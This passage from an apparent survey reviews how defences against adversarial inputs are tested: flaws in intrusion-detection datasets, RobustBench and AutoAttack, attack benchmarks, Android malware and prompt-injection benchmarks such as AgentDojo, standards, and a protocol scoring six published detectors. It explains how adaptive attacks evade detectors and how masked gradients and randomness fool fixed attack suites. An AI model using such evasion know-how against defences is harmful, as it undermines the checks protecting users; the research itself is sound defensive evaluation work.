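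Another fault is repetitive attacks. In CIC-IDS-2017, all the denial-of-service attacks request the same web page, so 97% of the replies total within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that no harmless flow in the data has. LUCID, a published neural network, uses 100 numbers per flow to recognise these attacks. Flood and colleagues matched its 99.7% accuracy with a random forest that used three numbers.

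Repetition also causes leakage between training and test data, because a random split puts near-copies in both sets, as it did with Maseno and colleagues' overlapping windows. Near-identical flows usually get near-identical explanations, so an autoencoder trained on explanations of malicious flows, as in the SHAP detector for IoT traffic, could show a very low false positive rate because its test flows nearly duplicate its training flows. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this. Flood and colleagues recommend training and testing on different attack classes or different datasets.

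The time of a flow can also reveal whether it is an attack. CADE, a system for recognising new kinds of traffic, had an F1 of 0.87 on password-guessing attacks it hadn't seen in training. But its input included the time of each flow, and the attacks in that dataset took place in short periods. Without the time, its F1 fell to 0.12.

Some labels are also wrong. Several datasets label background traffic as malicious and include attacks on closed ports, which achieved nothing. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* reports many more errors in how the creators of CIC-IDS-2017 and its successor ran the attacks, calculated the features and labelled the flows. If an evasion test starts from a harmless flow mislabelled as malicious, it counts the detector's correct answer as a successful attack.

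These problems are not limited to network data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Several are easy to fall into when building an explanation-based detector:

| Pitfall | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Data snooping | The SHAP background includes flows from the test period |
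| Biased parameter selection | The designer picks the threshold that works best on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | The designer compares SHAP with LIME but not with a simple rule on the raw features |
| Inappropriate performance measure | A high AUC hides the fact that most alarms would be false |
| Spurious correlation | The classifier recognises the attacker's operating system |

Arp and colleagues recommend using explanations to find spurious correlations. Mangiacapre and colleagues used SHAP values to find which field to attack, and the classifier's owner could have seen from the same values that the classifier relied too heavily on TTL. Fixing the classifier or the data would then remove the weakness, whereas adding a detector would leave it in place.

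### When feature-space tests are enough

Building real traffic and malware is slow, and there is a reasonable argument for testing a defence by changing feature values directly, which takes seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack, made of real traffic or malware, can exist only if a matching feature-space attack exists, because every real attack has some set of feature values. An attacker who can change those values freely has more options than one who has to build a working program, so a defence that withstands the freer attacker should also withstand the real one.

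This argument holds only if the feature-space search covers everything a real attacker could do. A 10% limit on changes to each feature would exclude the padded port scan, whose total has to rise from 600 to more than 1,400 bytes. A defence could pass a test with this limit and still fail against simple padding.

The search must also target the detector, as in any adaptive test. FGSM inputs made without regard to the detector are often flows that could not occur in real traffic, which makes them unusually easy to catch. Testing with them can therefore be closer to the defender's best case than to the worst.

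When both requirements hold, a failed search is useful evidence that the defence is strong. A successful search is harder to interpret, because the input it finds may be impossible. For each successful attack, the tester can then pass the input to a solver like the one in PANTS or try to build it by hand. Failed attacks don't need this step.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a classifier on unrealistic attacks, which are faster to generate, protects it against realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic attacks effectively protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). It brought limited benefit for text and little or none for Windows malware, however many unrealistic examples they used. The time saved would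 have been largest for malware, where the unrealistic attack, PGD, took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic one took 45.

They explain the difference by comparing where the attacks moved each input. In the botnet data, the unrealistic attacks pushed inputs in similar directions to the realistic ones, and about as far. In the malware data, they pushed inputs in other directions and much less far. In PANTS, PGD examples failed to protect the app classifiers, so network traffic doesn't always behave like the botnet data. One possible reason is that the realistic botnet attack also changed feature values, under extra rules, whereas PANTS had to produce packets.

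Someone testing a detector could use the same comparison. They could make a few hundred realistic attacks, compute their explanations, and check whether faster attacks on the same inputs change the attributions in similar directions and by similar amounts. If so, the faster attacks are a reasonable substitute for the rest of the test. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied only classifiers, so nobody yet knows how often the two kinds of attack would affect explanations similarly.

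## Benchmarks and official standards for comparing defences

Even careful tests of two detectors may not show which is better if they use different data, attacks and limits. A benchmark sets these for everyone. The best-known benchmark for adversarial inputs is RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers. The table lists what a common framework has to specify and how RobustBench specifies it.

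| What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise | RobustBench's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A defence wins on one dataset and loses on another | Test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet |
| Threat model | One designer allows larger changes than another | White-box attacker; L∞ limit of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet) or L2 limit of 0.5 |
| Attacks | A weak attack flatters a weak defence | The same four attacks for every entry |
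| Computing budget | More steps or retries break more defences | A fixed number of steps and queries |
| Metric | An average hides the attack that works | Share of images classified correctly despite every attack |
| Submission rules | Designers report their best run | The organisers repeat the test on the trained model |

DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged a defence's results over many attacks, which is misleading because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. Croce and colleagues count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, and call the share of safe images the robust accuracy.

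### How AutoAttack works

The four attacks form a package called AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Designers had often overestimated their defences because they ran PGD with poor settings, so AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to choose.

| Attack | What it uses | What it does | Budget per image |
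|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, usual loss | Gradients | Lowers the probability of the true class | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | Gradients | Pushes towards each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| FAB, targeted | Gradients | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | Outputs only | Changes random square patches and keeps what helps | 5,000 queries |

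Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. The project's documentation, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *robustbench*, includes an example with 50 images and two APGD attacks. The classifier got 46 images right before the attacks. The first attack fooled it on 19 of them and the second on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

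APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the attack has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best input found so far. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

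The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with very confident classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no decision, but it brings the probability of the first class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein instead use

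DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the true class, the maximum runs over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, this is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version in AutoAttack needs four. The standard package therefore can't run in full on an intrusion detector that only labels flows harmless or hostile. The tester could use the plain difference between the two scores instead, but that would no longer be the standard test.

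Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

### Entry rules and the reliability flag

Square Attack uses less information about the model than the three gradient attacks, so it should seldom succeed where they failed. If it lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, AutoAttack prints a warning, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable. Croce and colleagues added this flag because of a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced the accuracy to 7.4%.

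RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that these designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. They promise to relax the rules if such a test appears.

They wrote the rules for classifiers. Applied to the explainer inside a detector, the rules would give roughly these results:

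| Explainer | Non-zero gradients | No random choices | No optimisation loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | Usually | Yes, with a stored background | Yes |
| Plain gradient map, network made of linear pieces | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP or LIME | Not in ordinary software | Only if the random draws are fixed | Debatable, as they fit a model to each input |
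| MASK | Hard to obtain | Depends on the version | No |

So the rules exclude some explainers and admit others. But no defence can enter as a detector, because RobustBench requires a score for each class and counts only correct labels. Suppose attacks always fool a classifier, and its detector flags 90% of the altered images. The robust accuracy is still 0%, since a flagged image doesn't get its correct label. Counting flags as successes would raise it to 90%, but would also give 100% to a detector that flags everything. A fair score for detectors must also include the false positive rate, which the leaderboard has no column for.

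### The state of the leaderboard

The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms lists these leaders:

| Ranking | Year of best entry | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 2023 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 2023 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The first ranking's best robust accuracy was 66.6% in 2021. Progress has since slowed on the leaderboard or moved elsewhere. The project's code had not changed since March when Ecosyste.ms last checked it in August 2025. Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026. The newest of the leaderboard's 98 models for CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit was still from 2024.

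Sources from 2026 disagree about which model ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) and the documentation both rank a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first, with a robust accuracy of 75.3%. MeanSparse is a technique that modifies a network after training. The documentation ranks the same MeanSparse model second, with 73.1%.

The likely reason is that RobustBench records both each model's AutoAttack result and its lowest result from any evaluation, including attacks that outsiders submit. Bunzel ranks by the AutoAttack result, and the documentation apparently uses the lowest result. If so, somebody found an attack that beat AutoAttack by about two points. MeanSparse is supposed to make a network more robust, but the apparent improvement may have existed only under AutoAttack. In all six places where the documentation lists both a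 MeanSparse model and an unmodified network of the same design, the unmodified one scores higher.

Small departures from the standard test can also change how defences rank. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Fourth and fifth place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are less than half a point apart.

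Bunzel focuses on how much accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness. The 98 CIFAR-10 models average 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a related design. About half of the design matches across the whole analysis are approximate, but using only exact matches gives a similar gap of 7.9 points. A fair comparison between adversarial training and a detector would weigh this loss against the ordinary inputs that the detector would wrongly flag.

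### The argument over fixed attack suites

RobustBench's organisers defend a fixed suite of attacks mainly on practical grounds. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to attack each one, but too few people volunteered. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and, according to RobustBench's website, "cannot be standardized by definition". A fixed suite gives every entry the same test, and someone other than the defence's designer can run it. Croce and Hein add that even designers who tried to follow the published guidelines had produced bad evaluations.

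The first argument against a fixed suite of attacks is that it gives badly wrong results for some defences. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of a classifier and trained it very briefly. Ordinary PGD then lowered the accuracy by only a few points, although the network had no random or non-differentiable parts. An attack that worked around the masked gradients succeeded almost every time.

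Square Attack could still partly break these models, so Boytsov and colleagues combined three of them and picked one at random for each query, which defeated Square Attack. With an adversarially trained classifier behind it, the combination was 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, far above anything on the leaderboard, but only 18.2% accurate under an adaptive attack.

This model would be ineligible for RobustBench because it is random. A researcher who runs AutoAttack privately gets only an easily missed warning, and the AutoAttack version recommended for random models contains only gradient attacks, the kind that had failed. The designer of a detector based on Kernel SHAP, which also samples at random, could make the same mistake.

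Other failures are smaller. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) doubled AutoAttack's gradient steps and gave it more random starts. This had little effect on the accuracy of most defences tested, but SODEF's fell by about nine points. Another SODEF model ranks 17th in the CIFAR-10 list. According to *Auto-ART*, a newer attack called Margin Decomposition is stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

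*Auto-ART* also describes a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the best attack, the models did worse than random guessing. RobustBench ranks each entry for changes within one limit, so a model can deserve its rank and still fail when an attacker rotates the image. The study therefore doesn't contradict the claim that fixed suites are reliable, although *Auto-ART* treats it as doing so. It is a good reason not to read the ranking as a measure of security in general.

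A compromise is to automate part of the adaptation. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial inputs than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. The tool recombines known methods and can't invent new ones, so its results don't refute Tramèr and colleagues' earlier argument that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

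Both sides agree that passing a standard set of attacks does not prove a defence robust. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They disagree about how informative a ranking based on such a test is. It seems informative for ordinary adversarial training, since in 2021 the best-known attacks lowered the accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.06 points more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack's large errors occur on defences that add an unfamiliar component, as every explanation-based detector does.

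AutoAttack can also be a weak test of detectors, because it attacks only the scores the tester gives it. If those are the classifier's scores alone, the attack is oblivious, meaning it doesn't try to evade the detector, however strong it is against the classifier. A paper that reports catching 95% of AutoAttack images may therefore have tested its detector no more rigorously than a paper that used FGSM.

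### Ranking the attacks

The quality of a test also depends on which implementation of an attack the tester runs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its counts for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet add up to 650. Each attack was given the same total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

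To score an attack, the researchers plot the model's accuracy against the size of the allowed change. A good attack makes the curve fall early, so the area under it is small. They then build an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. With ρ as the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ as the size at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, and A as the area under a curve up to ε₀, the score is

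ξ = (ρε₀ − A_attack) / (ρε₀ − A_ideal)

If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, ρε₀ is 9. With an area of 3 for the ideal attack and 4.5 for the tested attack, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. A useless attack scores 0%. The final ranking averages the scores over several models, so an attack can't rank first by working well on only one.

Few attacks came close to the ideal across the different limits. For L∞ changes on CIFAR-10, the two versions of APGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. σ-zero was the best at changing as few pixels as possible, scoring 98.4% against the runner-up's 85.3%. No attack scored 100%, which supports combining several, as AutoAttack does. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size.

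Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. With an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all changes to an image, the inventors' version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10. The version in ART, a widely used library, scored 26% because it starts from five random points by default and runs out of budget. On ImageNet with an L2 limit, the inventors' version scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%, apparently because they use different default losses. A designer who reports that a detector withstood APGD should therefore name the library and its settings.

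AttackBench covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers and does not accommodate detectors. Its measure of attacker effort would also need to change. One Kernel SHAP explanation can require 100,000 passes through the classifier, so a budget of 2,000 would run out before the attacker received one suspicion score. Counting each call to the complete defence as one query would be fairer, since a real attacker could carry out the necessary computation.

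### Benchmarks for malware and network traffic

The closest match to this subject is a competition for Android malware detectors. ELSA, a European network for research on safe and secure AI, ran it at a security conference in April 2025. According to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, the organisers tested detectors against feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks, and changes in apps over time. *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on one of the submitted systems, confirms that the attacks leave the malware working.

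Each team trained its system on the organisers' data, ran the organisers' test code and submitted the output. In the feature-space track, a system had to return a label for each app and a score for how likely the app was to be malware. It could wrongly flag at most 1% of a set of harmless apps.

These rules allow rejection without any special scoring, because a malware scanner can treat "suspicious" and "malicious" as the same answer. If a team's explanation-based detector flags an app, the team could label it malware. Each evasive app caught this way would raise the detection rate, and each harmless app flagged would count towards the 1%. The published rules for this track also don't forbid random or non-differentiable parts.

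If the score guides the attack code, a team could use its detector to decide the label but leave the detector out of the score. The attack would then not be optimised to evade the detector. The organisers could prevent this by requiring the label to follow from the score.

Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives these figures for problem-space attacks. The attack column is labelled "100-PSA", which probably means the attacker could make up to 100 changes.

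| System | Harmless apps passed | Malware caught, no attack | Malware caught, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin classifier | 99.6% | 77.3% | 3.8% |
| Classifier with capped weights | 99.6% | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 99.6% | 59.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust | 99.0% | 78.3% | 77.7% |

Capping the weights helped only a little, which fits the finding by Pierazzi and colleagues that transplanted code also evades classifiers with capped weights. DeepTrust's performance barely dropped under attack. It classifies each app in several steps using deliberately dissimilar models, and an attack written for simpler classifiers may not handle that structure well. This result is the best reason so far to test DeepTrust with an attack designed specifically for it.

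An older Windows malware challenge, which Ecosyste.ms also lists, had separate tracks for defenders and attackers. This gives defenders opponents who can adapt, but the organisers distributed only feature values, so attackers didn't have to show that an altered program would still run.

Intrusion detection has no benchmark as complete. Researchers share datasets such as CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, but each chooses their own threat model, attacks, budget and metric. Two tests on CIC-IDS-2017 may therefore have only the dataset in common. PANTS, which uses a solver to build valid packet sequences, could supply the attacks for a benchmark, but somebody would still have to set the limits, make the attacks target the detector too, and host the results.

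### Benchmarks for prompt attacks

*Auto-ART* lists four benchmarks for language models. AgentDojo has 97 tasks for an agent and 629 test cases with injected instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases involving 17 tools. JailbreakBench has 100 kinds of harmful request and a growing collection of successful jailbreak prompts. HarmBench compares 18 attack methods on 33 models.

AgentDojo is the easiest benchmark to use for testing a detector because it measures both whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share of tasks completed fell from 69% without attacks to 45% with them. If a detector stops the agent whenever it detects an injection, the attack fails, but the task may fail too. A false alarm makes the task fail without preventing an attack. Together, the two measures show the benefit and harm of stopping the agent,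 but they don't separate the detector's mistakes from the agent's.

A benchmark that counts only successful attacks can't compare defences fairly, since a system that refuses every prompt would get a perfect score. JailbreakBench and HarmBench results need to be paired with results on a matching set of harmless requests, such as the safe prompts in XSTest.

### What the official documents provide

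An official document can define terms, prescribe how to test or manage a system, or set a mark that the system has to reach. Only a mark, or at least a fixed measurement, would let a buyer rank two defences. The main documents compare as follows:

| Document or tool | What it provides | A number for ranking two defences |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Vocabulary | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Vocabulary and real cases | None |
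| NIST Dioptra | Software for running tests | Whatever measure the user chooses |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Methods of assessment | Possible, if both tests use the same property and data |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Legal requirements | None |

In March 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published a new edition of its attack taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge. An evasion attack changes an input to fool a trained model, and a poisoning attack corrupts the model's training data. The edition treats generative models separately and covers prompt injection. It reviews defences and their weaknesses but does not prescribe a test, though designers who use its terms can tell whether they assumed the same attacker.

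ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues what attackers do to AI systems step by step, in the style of MITRE's older catalogue of computer intrusions. In one case, researchers evaded Cylance's malware scanner by adding text from a harmless program to malicious files. *Auto-ART* notes that version 5.3.0 of ATLAS also has cases involving malicious AI agents. ATLAS lists countermeasures too, including detecting adversarial inputs. A tester can use it to choose realistic attacks, but it doesn't measure how well a countermeasure works.

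Dioptra is NIST's open-source platform for testing models. NIST released a new version in July 2024. Users combine a dataset, a model, an attack and a defence, and the platform records the settings so that others can repeat the run. Recording the settings addresses the problem AttackBench exposed, that default settings differ between libraries. A laboratory could add an explanation-based detector as a component and score it by end-to-end attack success. But NIST doesn't prescribe a standard set of components, so scores from two laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories agree on one.

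The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks begins with a 2021 technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. The second part, a 2023 standard, covers formal methods, which are used to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. For example, the property may be that the label stays the same for all changes up to a given size. Evaluators could rank two defences by the share of inputs for which a proof succeeds, and no later attack within that size could overturn the result. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in preparation in 2025. The series doesn't specify what share is good enough. Proofs are also difficult for large networks, and for a detector they would have to cover the explainer and a second model as well.

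Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these with legal force. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to cause model errors. A detector could be one of these measures. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which the provider tested the system. Neither article fixes the test or the level, so two providers could both comply and publish figures that can't be compared.

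To help fill this gap, the article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The European standards bodies are to supply technical detail, and a provider that follows a standard officially adopted for this purpose is presumed to comply. *Auto-ART* cites an analysis by Panfili and colleagues that found legal difficulties in matching the article's terms to those researchers use. *Auto-ART*'s software labels its test results with the relevant parts of the AI Act and other frameworks. Without a required level, such a label shows which duty a test concerns but not whether the system fulfils it.

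Most of the detectors discussed so far may fall outside Article 15. The Act treats AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. That exclusion would normally apply to an intrusion detector or malware scanner. A system that picks out faces in a crowd is more likely to fall under Article 15, which could then also apply to a detector like AmI that protects the system.

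## A comparison protocol applied to published explanation-based detectors

RobustBench doesn't accept detectors, and intrusion detection has no complete benchmark, so researchers who want to compare two explanation-based detectors have to design their own test. The protocol below is a new synthesis, not a published standard. Its ten requirements come from the works in the last column. Several of those works deal with classifiers or with defences in general, so their requirements are reworded here to fit detectors.

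| Item | What the tester does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | States what the attacker wants, knows and can change, including the limit ε | Carlini and colleagues |
| Shared data and classifier | Runs every detector on the same inputs, guarding the same trained classifier | Croce and colleagues |
| Fixed false positive rate | Sets the threshold on unaltered inputs, at 1% or lower, and reports the detection rate | Carlini and Wagner |
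| Oblivious attacks | Attacks the classifier alone, as a minimum | Carlini and colleagues |
| Adaptive attacks | Attacks the classifier and detector together, and counts end-to-end success | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Forged explanations | Fools the classifier while matching an ordinary explanation | Zhang and colleagues |
| Valid inputs | Counts only inputs that somebody could really send or run | Pierazzi and colleagues |
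| Baseline without explanations | Runs a simple detector that uses no explanations on the same inputs | Arp and colleagues |
| Time per input | Times the explanation and the detector together, on named hardware | Warnecke and colleagues |
| Released code | Publishes the code, trained models, explainer settings and background data | Carlini and colleagues |

Carlini and colleagues see little value in oblivious attacks. Carlini and Wagner used them in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against these, and later regretted not making that clear. The protocol keeps oblivious attacks because most published results come from them, and because comparing them with attacks by someone who knows about the detector shows how much an attacker gains from that knowledge.

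Forged explanations need a test separate from adaptive attacks, even though an adaptive attacker could forge explanations. An adaptive attack may search for any input that the detector misses, so a failed attack doesn't show that explanations are hard to forge.

Released code saves other researchers a lot of work. According to Carlini and colleagues, when Athalye and colleagues re-tested defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a script that runs the whole defence on one input with a single command.

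### Six published detectors

The next table applies the protocol to six detectors: those of Fidel and colleagues, Ko and Lim, Güvenç Paltun and colleagues at Ericsson, Maseno and colleagues, Bhusal and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues (*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*). "Met" means the researchers report doing what the item requires. "Unmet" means they did something that falls short, or state that they left it out. "Not reported" means the paper gives no information. The column for Bhusal and colleagues' detector, PASA, covers its tests on images.

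| Item | Fidel and colleagues | Ko and Lim | Sharma and colleagues | Güvenç Paltun and colleagues | Maseno and colleagues | Bhusal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Unmet | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Met | Met |
| Shared data and classifier | Unmet | Unmet | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Fixed false positive rate | Unmet | Unmet | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Met |
| Oblivious attacks | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
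| Adaptive attacks | Unmet | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unmet | Met |
| Forged explanations | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unmet | Met |
| Valid inputs | Met | Met | Not reported | Not reported | Unmet | Met |
| Baseline without explanations | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Not reported | Not reported | Met |
| Time per input | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Met |
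| Released code | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Met |

All six studies include oblivious attacks, but only Bhusal and colleagues report adaptive attacks, forged explanations, timings or code. The other five studies each meet two or three of the ten items. Three are network studies from 2025 and 2026, and two are image studies from 2019 and 2021.

Some of the marks are generous. The image studies pass the item on valid inputs only because almost any set of pixel values is a valid image. Sharma and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance, but apparently using malicious flows, so their false positive rate may not hold for harmless traffic.

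Fidel and colleagues write that they generally followed the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, but they left testing against adaptive attackers to future work. Carlini and colleagues call the section on such tests the most important in any paper proposing a defence.

The altered inputs in Maseno and colleagues' test could not exist as traffic. Maseno and colleagues turned categories, such as the protocol, into whole-number codes and then used FGSM to shift the inputs by 0.1. A protocol with code 2 becomes 2.1, which matches no protocol. A flow can also belong to as many as five overlapping windows, and the attack changes each window separately, so one flow would need several different sets of values at once.

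Two of the network studies make claims about speed without giving running times. Sharma and colleagues describe their detector as fast and suitable for systems with limited resources, but they ran it on a Tesla V100, a graphics card for data centres. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues call their check real-time. In their simulation, the attack blocked the base station in about 157 milliseconds, so an explanation that took longer would come too late to prevent it.

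Code would also help readers resolve contradictions in the published results. Maseno and colleagues measured how well the GRU recognised each kind of traffic under FGSM. For backdoor attacks, their text gives an F1 of 0.67 but their table gives 0.00. For denial-of-service attacks, the text gives 0.14 but the table gives 0.78. Their printed detection rule flags a window when the explanation has changed little, which is the reverse of what they describe. They mention a notebook with the full results but don't link to it.

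### Good marks and good detection

PASA meets all ten items, but this only means that its designers ran and reported the tests. Its detection rates vary widely. The table compares PASA with two detectors that use no explanations, feature squeezing and MagNet, on the ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10. The limit ε is 8/255 for the first three attacks and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's. Each detection rate is measured at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unaltered images.

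| Attack | PASA, AUC | Feature squeezing, AUC | MagNet, AUC | PASA, detection rate | Feature squeezing, detection rate | MagNet, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 22.6% | 29.4% | 4.6% |
| PGD | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 12.8% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 82.2% | 38.7% | 57.2% |

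PASA has the highest AUC against every attack, but at the 1% threshold, feature squeezing catches more FGSM images than PASA does, and MagNet catches more images from the basic iterative method.

A threshold set on one group of ordinary images can give a different false positive rate on another, so Bhusal and colleagues measured the rate again on the test images. They found that MagNet's high detection rates, especially on their other CIFAR-10 classifier, came with high false positive rates.

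### Whether explanations add anything to raw features

None of the six studies shows that a detector performs better on explanations than on raw features or activations. Apart from sampling noise, an explanation depends only on the input and the classifier, so it can't contain information that those two lack. It can still help if it makes an abnormality easier for a small detector to learn. To test this, researchers would have to train the same detector separately on explanations and on raw features or activations.

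Fidel and colleagues list an earlier detector that uses inner-layer activations and quote its published average accuracy of 0.87. Their own detector had an AUC of about 0.97, but accuracy and AUC measure different things, and the two detectors were tested on different attacks. Carlini and Wagner had also already broken the earlier detector, and the guidelines that Fidel and colleagues cite advise against comparing a defence with a broken one. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, the SHAP values are shifted and rescaled activations, so their detector would probably do about as well if it were trained on the activations instead.

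Ko and Lim took the results for competing detectors from another paper. One of these detectors, which uses noise reduction rather than explanations, did better against FGSM at all three attack strengths. At ε = 0.1 it scored 0.951, compared with 0.923 for Ko and Lim's detector. Ko and Lim's detector scored slightly higher against PGD (0.984 to 0.972), although some of the competing detectors' figures in that comparison are for the closely related basic iterative method. Ko and Lim didn't train their autoencoder on the images themselves.

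The network studies don't settle the question either. Sharma and colleagues describe their comparison model inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the model used raw features. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues compared only detectors that use explanations, as did Maseno and colleagues.

Bhusal and colleagues provide the best evidence for explanation-based detection. On ImageNet photographs, PASA's average AUC was 0.87 with one classifier and 0.79 with another, while no rival averaged above 0.48. But on handwritten digits, PASA caught only 2.1% of images from the Carlini and Wagner attack at the 1% threshold, compared with 86.3% for MagNet.

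Even the ImageNet result doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The rival detector most similar to PASA also adds noise to an image and tracks the classifier's output, but uses no attributions. Two other differences could each explain some of PASA's lead. The rival tracks probabilities, while PASA tracks the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. The rival's designers also chose a noise level that leaves predictions on ordinary images unchanged, while PASA's designers looked for the level that best separates ordinary from adversarial images.

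Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA's two measurements separately: the shift in the class scores, which can be measured without an explanation, and the shift in the attributions. This comparison tests whether attributions add anything to the class scores, but not whether they add anything to the activations of the inner layers, which contain much more information.

Their own mathematics gives a reason to doubt that attributions add much. Take a network with a single layer, weights w and output F, and add noise Δ to the input x. The total change in the Integrated Gradients attributions is then approximately

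δ₂ ≈ |F(x + Δ) − F(x)| × Σ|Δᵢwᵢ| / |ΣΔᵢwᵢ|

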